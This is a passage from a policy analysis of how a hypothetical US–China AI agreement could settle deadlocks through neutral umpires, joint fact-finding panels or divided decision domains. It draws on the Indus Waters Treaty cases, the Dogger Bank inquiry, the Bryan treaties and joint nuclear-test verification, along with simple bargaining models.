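The Indus treaty gives Pakistan most of the water in three western rivers, but India may build hydroelectric plants on them upstream if the designs stay within set limits. Pakistan worries that a plant with too much storage or very low gates would let India control the flow. In January 2005, Pakistan became the first to use the treaty's neutral expert procedure when it asked the World Bank, which had helped broker the treaty, to appoint an expert on India's Baglihar dam.

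After consulting both governments, the Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineering professor, in May 2005. He held five meetings with the two sides, visited the dam and a hydraulic model of it, and drew on a register of about 13,000 dams. He ruled in February 2007, 21 months after his appointment. The Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) describes what each side wanted and what he decided.

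| Point in dispute | India | Pakistan | Lafitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates on the spillway, which lets floodwater past the dam | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Largest flood to plan for, in cubic metres a second | 16,500 | 14,900 | 16,500 |
| Working storage, in millions of cubic metres | 37.50 | 6.22 | 32.56 |
| Height of the turbine intakes | As designed | About 7 metres higher | 3 metres higher |
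| Height of the dam above the water | As designed | Too high | 1.5 metres lower |

India won most of this, including the argument over gates, which mattered most for later dams. But Pakistan's water minister urged India to respect the binding verdict and announced that Lafitte had found the design in violation of the treaty, according to Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007). Each government could tell its public that it had won. The two countries' commissioners later settled a kindred dispute, over how India had filled the reservoir in 2008, between themselves, The Hindu reported.

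Lafitte interpreted the treaty as well as doing calculations. The treaty's limits use phrases such as "sound and economical design", which he read as allowing, and even requiring, technology that did not exist in 1960. According to Dawn, a report concluded that his decision had reinterpreted the treaty and set precedents for later disputes. In 2013 an arbitration court in a separate case about India's Kishenganga plant ruled that the decision was binding only for Baglihar. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* shows that the two countries were still arguing about its effect before the next neutral expert. If a US–China agreement used similarly loose phrases, such as "adequate safeguards", a technical umpire would have to interpret them too.

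### Kishenganga and Ratle

India and Pakistan disagreed over who should hear the next case. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration, the treaty's tribunal for larger disputes, to consider the design of two more Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, while India wanted a neutral expert. The World Bank paused both appointments that December and resumed them only in 2022, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026). Aceris Law explains that the Bank then let both processes go ahead because it believed the treaty gave it no power to rank them.

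India boycotted the court but took its own case to the neutral expert, Michel Lino. In January 2025 Lino ruled that all seven of India's questions were within his powers. The Wire reported that India's foreign ministry said the ruling "upholds and vindicates" its position.

Pakistan's main worry by then was that India would finish Ratle before Lino ruled. It asked him to get India to promise not to pour concrete for part of the spillway until after his next visit. In April 2025 Lino replied that he could set the procedure for the case but had no power over construction, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). He warned that India might have to alter finished work if he ruled against the design.

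Later that month gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" and asked Lino to suspend the case. He refused in June, because agreeing would have let one side decide alone when the case stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and in November 2025 Lino heard Pakistan's lawyers and engineers in Vienna without India present.

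On 31 August 2026 the Court of Arbitration ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. It found that even if India's accusation of terrorism was true, it would not amount to a serious breach of a treaty about water, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). The court also ordered India to stop concreting Ratle's dam wall and intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, an order Lino could not make. India replied that the court was illegal and had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" over its sovereign decisions.

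In late November India still did not recognise the court. The Friday Times' *The Treaty That Cannot Be Put In Abeyance* (2026) notes that "an award cannot enforce itself". Lino's case continues, and specialists are now working on a modelling exercise. His final decision is due around July 2027, almost five years after his appointment.

### Why India accepted one expert and left the other

India gave up little in the Baglihar case. Lafitte approved the main features of the dam, and the Indian government said that his three changes came from calculations, "not from basic principles", so the case is weak evidence that India would have obeyed a ruling that stopped the project. Baglihar also involved only one forum, whereas in the later case two bodies were considering the same plants and each country preferred a different body. Aceris Law concludes that a treaty offering both an expert and a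 court should specify which goes first and how far one must follow the other's decisions.

Neither difference explains why India withdrew from Lino's proceedings. He was the kind of decision-maker India had asked for, he had accepted its questions, and he had not yet ruled on either design. India withdrew because of an attack unrelated to the technical dispute. It had also wanted to renegotiate the treaty, so the attack may have been an opportunity to leave as well as a reason. Either way, a careful remit did not protect the umpire from the wider conflict between the two countries. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could disrupt a US–China umpire's work in the same way.

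Lino could carry on without India because he already had its written case and had visited both plants in 2024. An AI umpire whose only access to a model was through B's laboratory would have nothing to test if B walked out. Publishing a model's weights is also harder to undo than pouring concrete, since India could in principle rebuild a spillway. An umpire ruling on releases would therefore need the power to order a short hold while the case was pending, or an agreement that imposed one automatically.

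### How the prospect of a ruling affects bargaining

An umpire can also influence disputes that never reach a ruling. In the invented case, restricted release is worth 7 points to A and 6 to B, while each side's favourite outcome is worth 10 to that side. Let *p* be the probability that the umpire's answer leads to a hold; otherwise, release is immediate.

If the case goes to the umpire, A expects 10*p* points and B expects 10(1 − *p*). A prefers restricted release if 10*p* is less than 7, which means *p* is below 0.7. B prefers it if 10(1 − *p*) is less than 6, which means *p* is above 0.4. Both would therefore rather settle when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.55, for instance, A expects 5.5 points from the umpire and B expects 4.5.

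But each side acts on its own estimate of *p*. Suppose the true figure is 0.55, but A puts it at 0.75 and B at 0.35. A expects 7.5 points from the umpire and B expects 6.5, so both turn down restricted release, though both overestimate their chances. Whenever A's estimate is more than 0.3 above B's, at least one side refuses. Such optimism is easy to imagine when each government hears mainly from its own experts.

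B's laboratory may also have run the agreed test already. B then has no reason to settle if the model scored well below the threshold, and will be eager to settle if it scored far above. A can learn something from B's eagerness and hold out for the full 90 days. A very clear test therefore produces fewer compromises, because the likely winner can predict the answer. Such cases are also quick to decide, so this isn't necessarily bad.

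### Making the umpire choose one side's proposal

In a dispute about a quantity, such as the length of a hold, an umpire may be tempted to split the difference, which gives each side a reason to start from an extreme position. **Final-offer arbitration** is meant to discourage this by having each side submit one proposal and requiring the umpire to choose one of them unchanged. American baseball clubs and players settle some salary disputes this way.

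At Baglihar, India's figure for storage was 37.5 million cubic metres, Pakistan's was 6.22 million, and Lafitte's was 32.56 million. If he had been required to choose between the two countries' figures, he would presumably have chosen India's, because it was much closer to his own. Had Pakistan known of such a rule, it would have had good reason to ask for more than 6.22 million.

The economist Henry Farber worked out how far this pressure goes in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980). In his model, the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to their own view of the fair outcome, which neither side knows exactly. If A asks for one more day of hold, it gains a day if it wins but is less likely to win. B faces the same trade-off when it asks for one day less. If both sides are indifferent to risk, the offers settle at equal distances from *m*, the median of the arbitrator's likely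 views, and the gap between them is 1/*f*(*m*), where *f*(*m*) is the probability density at *m*.

Suppose the umpire's idea of a fair hold follows a bell curve centred on 45 days with a standard deviation of 10. A then asks for 57.5 days and B for 32.5, a gap of about 25 days, and each wins half the time. If the standard deviation is 20 days, the offers are 70 and 20. The rule doesn't bring the two sides together, and the less they know about what the umpire considers fair, the further apart they stay. In Farber's model, a side that dislikes risk makes a more moderate offer, which wins more often but brings a less favourable result on average.

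The two sides could still avoid the gamble by settling first, but final-offer arbitration may not encourage this as much as might be expected. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1992), Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel had pairs of players bargain over money. The pairs failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under ordinary arbitration. The "fair" awards came from the same distribution under each system, so a harsher or less predictable arbitrator could not explain differences in the results. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and a pair that failed to agree lost the whole sum. They were also rarer when the arbitrator's awards were more uncertain.

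That is fairly discouraging for either kind of umpire, since the two sides lose less by disagreeing when someone else can decide. But the comparison with bargaining without an arbitrator applies only if deadlock hurts both sides. When a tie lets B release its model, B loses nothing from deadlock, and the prospect of an umpire gives it a reason to bargain that it would otherwise lack.

Either side could make restricted release its final offer. Suppose the umpire would choose it over either extreme nine times in ten, and would toss a coin between a full hold and immediate release. If both sides propose their favourites, each can expect 5 points. If B switches to restricted release, its expected score rises to 5.4 and A's to 7.3. If A switches instead, A can expect 6.3 and B 6.4. Each side gains by switching alone but gains more if the other switches instead, so both may hold out and end up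 with the coin toss.

The method also works only for a narrow set of questions, such as the length of a hold or the terms of restricted access. It makes no sense for a question of fact, such as whether a model solved 100 tasks, because such a question has a right answer and the umpire should not have to endorse the less inaccurate of two wrong ones. Choosing the better proposal also requires judging what is fair, which the governments may not want an engineer to do.

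### Testing a model without handing it over

To answer even a narrow question, the umpire needs evidence from a laboratory that wants to protect its model, so the test could run on the laboratory's premises. The laboratory would first give the umpire a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The umpire's team would bring sealed tasks, run them on machines with no outside connection, and let the laboratory check that only the result left the building. The two governments would learn only whether the model had reached the threshold. The full record would stay on site under both sides' seals.

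American, Russian and international inspectors worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads from 1996 to 2002. They designed equipment to measure the plutonium inside a closed container and show only a red or green light. The warhead's owner feared that the equipment would leak the warhead's design, and the inspectors feared that the owner had rigged the equipment. The countries never used the system. An AI test would have to overcome both fears.

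One yes-or-no answer reveals little about a model's score, but A could narrow the score down by asking repeatedly. If A could choose a new threshold each time, four answers would place the score within one of 16 bands, each about six percentage points wide. The agreement should therefore limit how many questions A can ask about one model. The tasks also need to be kept secret, because a laboratory that sees them can train its next model to pass. Tasks about cyberattacks may need to be as secret as the classified American benchmark. The umpire's team could write the tasks itself, but it would need people with the relevant knowledge, and both governments would have to trust them with it.

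The fingerprint shows that two files are identical, but not that the laboratory lacks a stronger model on another server or that the company will later offer customers the version the umpire tested. Checking which version customers get would take continuing access to the company's computers. A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since better prompting or new tools may bring it out later. This matters most for B, which could pass the test honestly and still release something dangerous.

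Cryptographers can prove that a particular hidden model produced a particular answer without revealing its weights, but the proofs take so much more computing than running the model that they are impractical for long tests of the largest models. Special chips that certify which program they ran are much faster. But both governments would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, which would probably be American. Researchers have also defeated such protections when they had physical access to the machine, which B's laboratory would have as its owner. People would still need to be in the room whichever method was used.

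### Binding and advisory answers

The five questions that helped explain earlier refusals have different answers depending on whether the umpire's rulings are binding or advisory, although secrecy is equally difficult in both cases.

| | Binding answer | Advisory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The loser must comply | The loser may refuse |
| Choice of umpire | Both sides will fight over the list of candidates | Less is at stake, though an adverse opinion could embarrass a government |
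| Secrets | The umpire must see enough to answer | The same |
| Ways to block or leave | The umpire needs power to continue without an absent side | The loser can lawfully ignore the answer |
| Security | Works only if neither side can remove a listed question by itself | A government may still object to any outside review |

Whether a ruling is binding or advisory also affects the bargaining. Suppose B has a 60% chance of losing before the umpire but would obey an advisory finding only half the time. The chance of a hold is then 30%. B settles only if the chance of a hold is above 40%, so it would rather wait for the finding. With a 60% chance of losing, B would settle only if it expected to comply more than two-thirds of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a binding ruling that B thinks it can defy.

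A government could commit itself to something between an advisory opinion and a binding ruling. It might promise to delay a release for ten days after an adverse opinion and explain in writing why it disagreed. Alternatively, the umpire's decision could stand unless both governments voted to set it aside. This would bind the loser as much as a binding ruling, because the winner would never vote to overturn a decision in its favor. WTO members use a version of this rule to adopt panel reports, and the United States avoided the adoption of a report by appealing to the Appellate Body when it had no judges.

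Judging by the binding rulings they have accepted before, the two governments would most readily accept a question that comes from a closed list, has a fixed consequence, and can be answered by counting solved tasks. India left Lino's case even though it also had a closed list and the kind of expert India preferred. The agreement therefore needs a rule for what happens if one side abandons the umpire. The most useful rule would probably keep the hold in place for a fixed period if B withdrew and end it if A did, so that neither could gain by leaving.

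## Joint fact-finding panels

The two governments could send a technical question to a fact-finding panel instead of an umpire. Their own experts would examine the evidence together and leave the decision to the governments.

Suppose the joint body ties on whether State B's new model crosses the capability threshold. It sends the panel a question from a list both governments approved in advance, such as how many of 200 set tasks the model can solve with certain tools. State A and State B each name two experts to the panel. The four experts write down their method before anyone runs the model, carry out the test together, work from the same logs, and report to both governments by a deadline.

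Neither government has to act on the panel's report. If the body votes again and still ties, the default outcome applies, as it would have without the panel. A panel therefore breaks a tie only if its findings change a government's mind, or if the governments have promised to act on them. The advisory board in the Iran deal had the same weakness.

### Panels that can tie

A panel of four experts, two from each side, can split evenly just as the body did. A tie is less likely on the panel because all four can check the logs to see whether the model solved a task, and a scientist who denies what is in the logs will lose the respect of colleagues. But a government can name experts whose careers depend on it, and a panel of such experts may tie on every important question.

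A chair from a third country gives the panel an odd number of votes. When the national experts split evenly, the chair's view becomes the finding. The chair is then in effect an advisory umpire, and A and B could use the same shortlisting methods as for an umpire. A chair can also help without voting, for example by drafting wording that both sides can sign or deciding whether to repeat a test that crashed.

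The panel also needs a way to report disagreement. If everyone must sign a single report, any expert can hold it up until the others soften it, and the governments may end up with something too vague to use. The panel could instead list the findings everyone accepts, the findings someone disputes, and the questions no one could answer. It can always finish a report like that, and the governments learn exactly where their experts disagree. But a partisan expert could mark every awkward finding as disputed. Requiring dissenters to state what evidence would change their minds would make this a little harder.

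### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, had received reports that enemy torpedo boats might attack. A Russian transport that had fallen behind then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides, though the only ship later identified there was Swedish. A few hours later, Rozhestvensky's battleships came upon about thirty British trawlers near the Dogger Bank and fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six others, sank a boat and hit one of their own cruisers.

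Britain was Japan's ally, and there was talk of war. France suggested a commission of inquiry under the Hague Convention of 1899, which left governments free to decide how to respond to a commission's report. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, Britain and Russia agreed on 25 November to a commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria. The admirals had to assign blame as well as find facts. The Manawatu Herald's *The Dogger Bank Outrage* (1905) noted that the Austrian's finding would be final if the other four split evenly.

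The commission reported on 26 February 1905. The translation in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905) shows how much support each main finding had.

| Support | Finding |
|---|---|
| All five admirals | The trawlers did nothing hostile |
| All five | Rozhestvensky did what he could to stop his ships firing on boats he recognised as trawlers |
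| A majority | No torpedo boats were nearby, and opening fire was not justifiable |
| A majority | Rozhestvensky's standing orders were not excessive in wartime |
| A majority | He should have told nearby countries that the trawlers needed help |
| The Russian alone | Suspicious vessels approached with hostile intent and provoked the firing |
| No finding | What the ships were aiming at, and why they kept firing to port |

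A panel of only the British and Russian admirals would have agreed that the fishermen were innocent but deadlocked over the torpedo boats. Adding three admirals from other countries made a majority finding possible, and the Russian admiral could still put his disagreement on record.

The admirals bargained over the wording. According to a press account, *The North Sea Outrage*, the British admiral wanted to write that Rozhestvensky "had no right to fire", and the American supported him. The Russian admiral, Dubasov, threatened not to sign. The French admiral intervened, and the British and American admirals gave way. The final wording, "not justifiable", means nearly the same thing but sounds less like a criminal charge. The report ends with a statement that its findings cast no discredit on Rozhestvensky's military qualities or humanity.

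Readers disagreed about which side the report favored. According to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *The Dogger Bank Enquiry* (1905), the American admiral thought the report upheld practically all of the British case, while American newspapers mocked it as a whitewash of Russia. Russia accepted the report and paid Britain about $300,000 in damages.

Both governments could accept this result. Britain had a unanimous finding that its fishermen were blameless, and Russia had avoided a verdict against its navy's honour. But Russia was already fighting one war and had good reason to avoid another, which may have mattered more than the drafting. The findings also concerned a single past event and put no limits on the Russian navy's future actions. A finding that B's model has crossed a threshold could delay a valuable product, so B would have more reason to resist it than Russia had.

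The admirals were quick by diplomatic standards, but the report came 93 days after the agreement. A panel that took as long would report three days after A's 90-day hold ended.

### The Bryan treaties

William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, tried to make such inquiries routine. Under his plan, a dispute that diplomats could not settle would go to a standing commission of five. Each country would choose one of its own citizens and one person from another country, and the two governments would agree on the fifth. Neither could use force until the commission had reported, after which each could act as it liked. *Secretary Bryan's Peace Plan* (1914) lists China among the countries that had accepted the idea in principle by the end of June 1914. The United States and China signed their treaty in Washington on 15 September.

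Britain signed a version the same day. Its text, in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive, FCDO (1914), covers disputes "of every nature whatsoever", apart from those the two countries settled under other agreements. The commission had a year to report. The treaty has no exception for national security, though both governments were careful to include such exceptions when they agreed to binding rulings. They could probably accept so broad a commitment because they would not have to follow the report.

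For AI, the equivalent of the ban on using force during the inquiry would be a hold on release while the panel works. A year would be too long for a laboratory to wait, so the hold would need to be much shorter and end on a fixed date, whether or not the panel had reported.

The treaty with China took effect in October 1915, but the two governments were slow to set up its commission. A note in *Treaty between China and The United States for the Advancement of Peace* (1916) records that in May 1916 they extended the deadline for organising it from 22 April to 1 August. Neither country is known to have used the commission against the other.

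It is unclear whether the treaty still binds anyone, because the Republic of China signed it, and since 1949 that government has controlled little beyond Taiwan. The treaty's age is not the obstacle, since the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's treaty database still lists the British version, *Treaty Between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914), as in force.

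The People's Republic has disowned at least one of the Republic of China's legal commitments, its acceptance of the World Court's jurisdiction. A 1965 State Department letter gives only a hint of American practice. The letter, cited in a note to the *Taiwan Friendship, Commerce, And Navigation Treaty*, treated parts of a 1946 treaty as suspended in the areas of China that the Republic did not control. It concerned a different treaty, so it cannot settle the status of the 1914 treaty. A US–China panel on AI would need a new agreement in any case, because neither government is likely to let the other's experts into a laboratory on the basis of a disputed 1914 treaty.

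In January 1989 the United States invoked its Bryan treaty with Chile to have a commission investigate the 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Chile returned to elected government in 1990, and that June the two countries agreed to give the commission a much narrower task, according to the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992). Chile would pay compensation without admitting liability, and the commission would decide only the amount.

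The five commissioners worked from confidential written arguments and heard no witnesses. They decided unanimously in January 1992, three years after the American request. The two governments had agreed beforehand that Chile would pay whatever sum the commissioners set, which made an otherwise advisory decision binding. The commissioners never had to say who was responsible for the bombing. The case is good evidence that rivals can use a panel for a narrow question once they have settled the more contentious one, but we can learn little from it about how a panel would handle an accusation.

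### Measuring together in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a dispute closer to the one over B's model. They signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, which the Soviet Union denied.

The United States and the Soviet Union could record the same tremor and still disagree about the size of the explosion. A seismometer measures shaking, and the formula that converts shaking into kilotons depends on the rock. The rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test could therefore overestimate its size by a factor of two or more. The two sides could also dispute any correction for the rock.

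American officials wanted to measure the size of an explosion with a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface track how fast the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviet side preferred seismometers, which work at a distance from the bomb. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions by both methods. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

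The experiment gave both sides data on the same explosions and practice at working on each other's test sites, but it did not end the argument over which method was better. In June 1990 the two countries signed a protocol that allowed both methods for larger tests, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December. Relations had also improved a good deal by then, so it is hard to say how much the experiment contributed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test two months before the treaty took effect, so nobody ever used the new rules to check a Soviet explosion.

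In the experiment, the scientists compared measuring methods on two new explosions that neither side was complaining about. Nobody asked them to judge the accusation that had caused the dispute, that earlier Soviet tests had broken the limit.

A similar rehearsal for AI would be fairly easy to arrange. American and Chinese companies have both published the weights of some of their models, so teams from the two countries could run the same test on one model from each country without entering any company's laboratory. If the teams got different scores, they could find out why before a real dispute depended on the results.

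### Why the method has to come first

Scores would probably differ, because testing a model involves many choices that can each change the result, such as how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any of the 200 tasks on one try. With one attempt per task, it solves about 40. If the testers allow five attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works, the chance per task rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the model solves about 134. If the threshold is 100 tasks, the model reaches it only under the second method.

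No fixed formula converts one score into the other. A different model might be unable to solve half the tasks and have a 40% chance of solving each of the rest on each attempt. It would also solve about 40 tasks with one attempt per task, but with five attempts per task it would solve only about 92 and stay below the threshold.

The number of attempts a model should get at a test task depends on the danger being tested. Five attempts may be realistic for hacking, because a hacker can try five attacks and see which one gets in. A single attempt may be fairer for a novice who asks for help growing a dangerous microbe, because the novice may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. The choice is partly a judgement about how people would use the model outside the test, and the two governments need to make it when they write the agreement.

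| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | A model may solve more tasks if the testers show it examples or tell it to plan first |
| Tools | A model that can run code can find and fix its own mistakes |
| Effort | More computing time lets a model work longer on each task |
| Safeguards | A model that refuses a task fails it, even if it knows how to do it |

A would usually want the more generous settings and B the more restrictive ones. A could reasonably say that real attackers will use the best tools they can find, and B could reasonably answer that a test with elaborate tools measures the tools as much as the model. Once the score is known, each side will be tempted to defend whichever method puts the model on its preferred side of the threshold. The experts therefore need to agree on the method before the first run, including when they may repeat a run that crashed.

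A fixed method goes out of date, and somebody may discover a better way to prompt the model a week after the test. The panel could therefore report two results. The score under the fixed method would count towards the threshold, and the highest score either team reached in a few days of testing with any method would serve as a warning.

In the free trial, a success is much more informative than a failure. If A's experts get the model to solve 120 tasks and B's experts can replay the runs, B can hardly deny that the model can solve them. If B's experts get it to solve only 80, A can say that they didn't try hard enough, and the logs may not show whether they did.

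### What officials and researchers have proposed for AI

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for less than a joint panel. Bessent, the treasury secretary, has spoken of exchanging testing methods with China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) likewise recommends that government experts regularly share how they test models and reduce risks. It favours "parallel" work, in which neither country adopts a test or safeguard as a concession to the other. It also attributes some of the trouble at the 2024 Geneva talks to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. An agreement on a panel could avoid such a mismatch by setting the same minimum qualifications for both sides' experts.

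Some Chinese scholars would go a little further. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the same article, supports exchanges on testing methods and incident reporting but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". If Chinese officials share that view, experts from both countries would have to write the panel's method together from the start, because China would not accept an American test with Chinese observers.

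The two countries already agree fairly well on which AI risks to worry about. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The comparison covers documents collected by April 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI. It is also much easier to agree that unreliable models are a risk than to agree on how many attempts a test should allow.

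Proposals on incidents are more cautious. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends voluntary notices that are limited to technical facts and explicitly exclude questions of blame. Each government would describe its own incident, and neither would see the other's logs. Yet a joint investigation might be most useful when blame is the issue. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. A government that thinks it is under attack will not be reassured by the suspected attacker's summary, but it might believe logs that its own experts had examined.

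Under international aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft may take part. When a Boeing jet crashed in southern China in 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry and helped to read the flight recorders. Governments have no comparable rules for AI incidents, and investigators might learn much more about a company's secrets from a frontier model's logs than they would from a flight recorder.

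So far, most of the joint work has been unofficial. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. This is useful preparation because experts need to agree on what terms such as "incident" and "capability" mean before they can write a shared test. But neither government has announced a joint test of a model or a joint investigation of an incident. China was also not among the first members of an international network of AI safety institutes that began work on shared testing in November 2024.

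### How shared findings affect the bargaining

Even an advisory report can help A and B settle if an umpire will decide the case when they don't agree. In the invented case, A prefers restricted release to going to the umpire if A thinks the chance of a hold is below 70%, and B prefers it if B thinks the chance is above 40%. They refused to compromise earlier because A put the chance at 75% and B put it at 35%. If a report moved both estimates to between 40% and 70%, both would prefer restricted release.

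These estimates could come from different beliefs about the model. Suppose the agreement is unclear whether the threshold covers a model working with its customers' tools, and both sides think there is a 50% chance the umpire will say it does.

| | A's belief | B's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The model crosses the threshold without tools | 50% | 10% |
| It crosses only with tools | 50% | 50% |
| It does not cross at all | 0% | 40% |
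| Resulting chance of a hold | 75% | 35% |

The last row is the chance that the model crosses without tools plus half the chance that it crosses only with them. Suppose the panel tests the model and all its experts agree that it crosses only with tools. Both sides then put the chance of a hold at 50%. Each expects 5 points from the umpire, so both prefer restricted release. They would still settle if they differed somewhat on how the umpire will read the agreement, for example if A put the chance of a hold at 65% and B put it at 45%.

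The other possible findings would not produce a compromise. If the model crosses without tools, A can expect a full hold and has no reason to accept 7 points. If it doesn't cross at all, B can expect to release it and has no reason to accept 6. Either way, the panel would still save time, because the umpire would have little left to decide.

All of this assumes that a side that refuses to settle faces an umpire or some other consequence. If a tie lets B release its model, B gets its 10 points whatever the panel finds. The panel's report could still sway B by alarming its government, which may not have known what its own laboratory had built. The report could also embarrass B if A published it.

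Agreeing on the facts cannot settle whether a hold is worth the delay. Suppose all the experts agree that 90 days of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. That cut of two percentage points justifies the delay only if the accident would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay. If A thinks it would do 100 times as much harm and B thinks 20 times, A could vote for the hold and B against it, even though both accept every number in the report.

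Better evidence about the size of a likely accident might bring the two figures closer. But B's laboratory would bear most of the losses from waiting, while an accident could harm people in both countries. A and B also differ in how much they value being ahead of a rival, and experiments can't correct those values.

### What the two governments would have to accept

A panel does well on two of the five tests that help predict what the governments will tolerate, because its report binds nobody and each government chooses its own experts.

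Secrets are harder to protect with a panel than with an umpire, because a panel includes the rival's own experts. If they ran a model, its answers might help them train one of their own, and any weakness they found could help their government attack the model's users. The laboratory's side would learn something too, since the tasks those experts brought would show what their government knows about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

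Recent American decisions suggest that this fear is strong. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found unknown software flaws. In June the American government restricted foreign access to that family of models, and in July it still limited the most capable one to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander support talks with China but would keep access to American models off the agenda. A joint test of an unreleased American model therefore looks infeasible for now.

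The nuclear scientists faced a similar problem in 1988, because cables so close to a bomb could pick up signals that revealed something about its design. The 1990 protocol let the host country use equipment to block those signals. An AI panel could similarly limit what its experts see, as an umpire's test might. But each side would trust the result partly because its own experts had read the logs, so hiding the logs would remove much of the reason for having a panel. If only the neutral chair could read them, the national experts would have to take the chair's word, and the panel would work much like an umpire.

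A government could also block the panel by refusing to name experts or withholding the model. The agreement could let the remaining members continue and record the refusal, but they might have nothing to test. As with an umpire, continuing the hold if B stalled and ending it if A did would discourage both governments from stalling.

A panel interferes less with the two governments' security decisions than a court or an umpire does. It can report that a model solved 108 tasks without judging whether that endangers anyone, which leaves each government to decide what its own safety requires. Neither could easily object on security grounds to a panel that tested only published models or examined an accident whose details a company had already released. But B might call its unreleased model a security secret before the experts had asked any questions.

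## Dividing the decisions between the two sides

An umpire or a panel needs evidence that a government may want to hide. The two governments could avoid showing it by agreeing in advance which of them decides which questions. Each government's decision would settle any disagreement over a defined class of questions, called its decision domain.

The two sides could divide decisions by territory, so that each decides for its own laboratories, or by subject, so that one sets the rules for testing and the other sets the rules for reporting. They could also give each side a limited number of votes to use on the disputes it cares about most.

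### Each side decides for its own laboratories

Division by territory is easy to accept because it changes little. Each government already has authority over the companies in its own country. In the invented case, State B's laboratory made the model, so B would release it at once and get 10 points, while State A would get none.

Suppose A's laboratory finishes a similar model a month later, so the two states' positions are reversed, and A releases its model too. Each state has gained 10 points from its own model and nothing from its rival's. If both had chosen restricted release, each would have gained 6 points from its own model and 7 from the other's, or 13 in all. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state loses 4 points by restricting its own model whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to restrict first.

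Letting each state make the final decisions about the *other's* laboratories is no better. Each would order a 90-day hold on its rival's model, and each would again get 10 points. Requiring approval from both states, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does for some training runs, leads to the same two holds.

Dividing decisions by territory makes sense when they mostly affect the state making them, such as which agency tests a model or how a laboratory vets its staff. It works badly for decisions about releasing models, because a model that helps hackers can harm people in either country. It can also be unclear which side's laboratory a model comes from. A company with its headquarters in B might train a model in a third country on chips from A, then publish the weights for anyone to download.

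The two states could instead divide the decisions by market, with each choosing which models companies may sell to its residents. A could then block sales of B's model to its residents, but it couldn't stop a hacker elsewhere from using the model to attack them.

### Trading one subject for another

Dividing the decisions by subject can leave both states better off if they care about different things. Suppose the body has to set rules for testing models and for reporting how much computing each laboratory uses, and the states disagree about both. Each state divides 100 points between the two subjects to show how much it values getting its way on each. A puts 80 on testing and 20 on reporting, while B puts 30 on testing and 70 on reporting.

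| Who decides | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|
| A decides testing, B decides reporting | 80 | 70 |
| A fair coin settles each subject | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| B decides testing, A decides reporting | 20 | 30 |

In general, if A puts *a* of its 100 points on testing and B puts *b*, assigning testing to A and reporting to B gives A *a* points and B 100 − *b*. Both do better than with a coin toss if *a* is above 50 and *b* is below 50.

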